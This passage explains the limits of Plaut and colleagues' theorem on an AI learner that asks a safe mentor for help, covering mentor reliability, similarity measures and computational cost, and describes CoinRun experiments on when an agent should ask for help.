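The mentor also has to be safe. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster at each step survives a million steps with a probability of about e^(−100), so a learner that does almost as well has achieved nothing. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application.

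The mentor must also always answer on time, because the learner needs an answer before it acts and can't predict when it will next meet an unfamiliar state. At ten steps per second, the run of 100 million steps lasts about 116 days, and a million questions means one every ten seconds on average. This rate stays about the same throughout the run, because most questions are for training and come at random times. The learner asks less often only in the sense that a longer run needs questions at a smaller share of its steps.

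The settings k and ε depend on the horizon T, so the learner must know T in advance. Plaut and colleagues say that standard methods remove this requirement by restarting with a longer horizon whenever the old one runs out. But restarting seems to fail for the safety guarantee, as it does for the learner that reads an unreliable sign, because it can't free the learner from a trap entered in an earlier run.

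The most demanding assumption is that the learner can judge how similar two states are. It must be able to compute the distance to the nearest relevant past state, though it doesn't need to know L or the coordinates that describe a state. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

Local generalization for transitions can also fail in harmless situations. Suppose the mentor is a driver who passes an obstacle on the left when the obstacle is slightly to the right of centre, and on the right when it is slightly to the left. Near the centre, either choice is safe, but they lead to different positions, and the condition depends on the positions, not on how good they are. The mentor's actions in two nearly identical states can therefore have very different results, so no L is large enough to satisfy the condition.

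A different description of the states can always fix this by placing any two states with different mentor actions at least 1/L apart. But a learner that could measure distances in this description would already know where the mentor's action changes, which it was supposed to learn by asking. The theorem's practical value therefore depends on whether there is an available measure of similarity that separates dangerous differences from harmless ones without already encoding where the mentor's action changes.

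The predictor is also slow. For smooth states, the finite approximation of the class contains up to (41T)^d policies. With d = 1 and T = 100 million, that is about 4 billion weights to update after each training question. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### Experiments and newer work

No experiment has tested the full algorithm, but some have tested whether an agent can tell when to ask. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) and Czempin and colleagues (2026) on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over walls and gaps to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, and the agent learns to collect it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters move the coin to a random place, the agent runs past it to the wall at the right end.

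In the 2026 experiments, the agent could ask for help at any step, and a mentor then controlled it for the rest of the level. The experimenters compared rules for when to ask against a baseline that decides at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Two simple rules did best. One asks when the agent's most likely action has a low probability. The other asks with a fixed probability at every step, so it mostly interrupts levels that are taking a long time. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than the random baseline.

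Plaut points out that the second rule works only because running to the wall does no harm in this game. The agent can wait until it has obviously failed, which would be too late near a trap. CoinRun resets after each level, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem, but it suggests that the theorem's test for familiarity is hard to carry out. A coin in a new place is a small change on the screen, and the better-known detectors missed its importance.

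Plaut's overview also lists theoretical work with Liaw (2026) on learning without asking for help. Plaut and colleagues mention one possibility, learning from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as when someone becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their present model leaves this out because the learner's only feedback is the mentor's answers.
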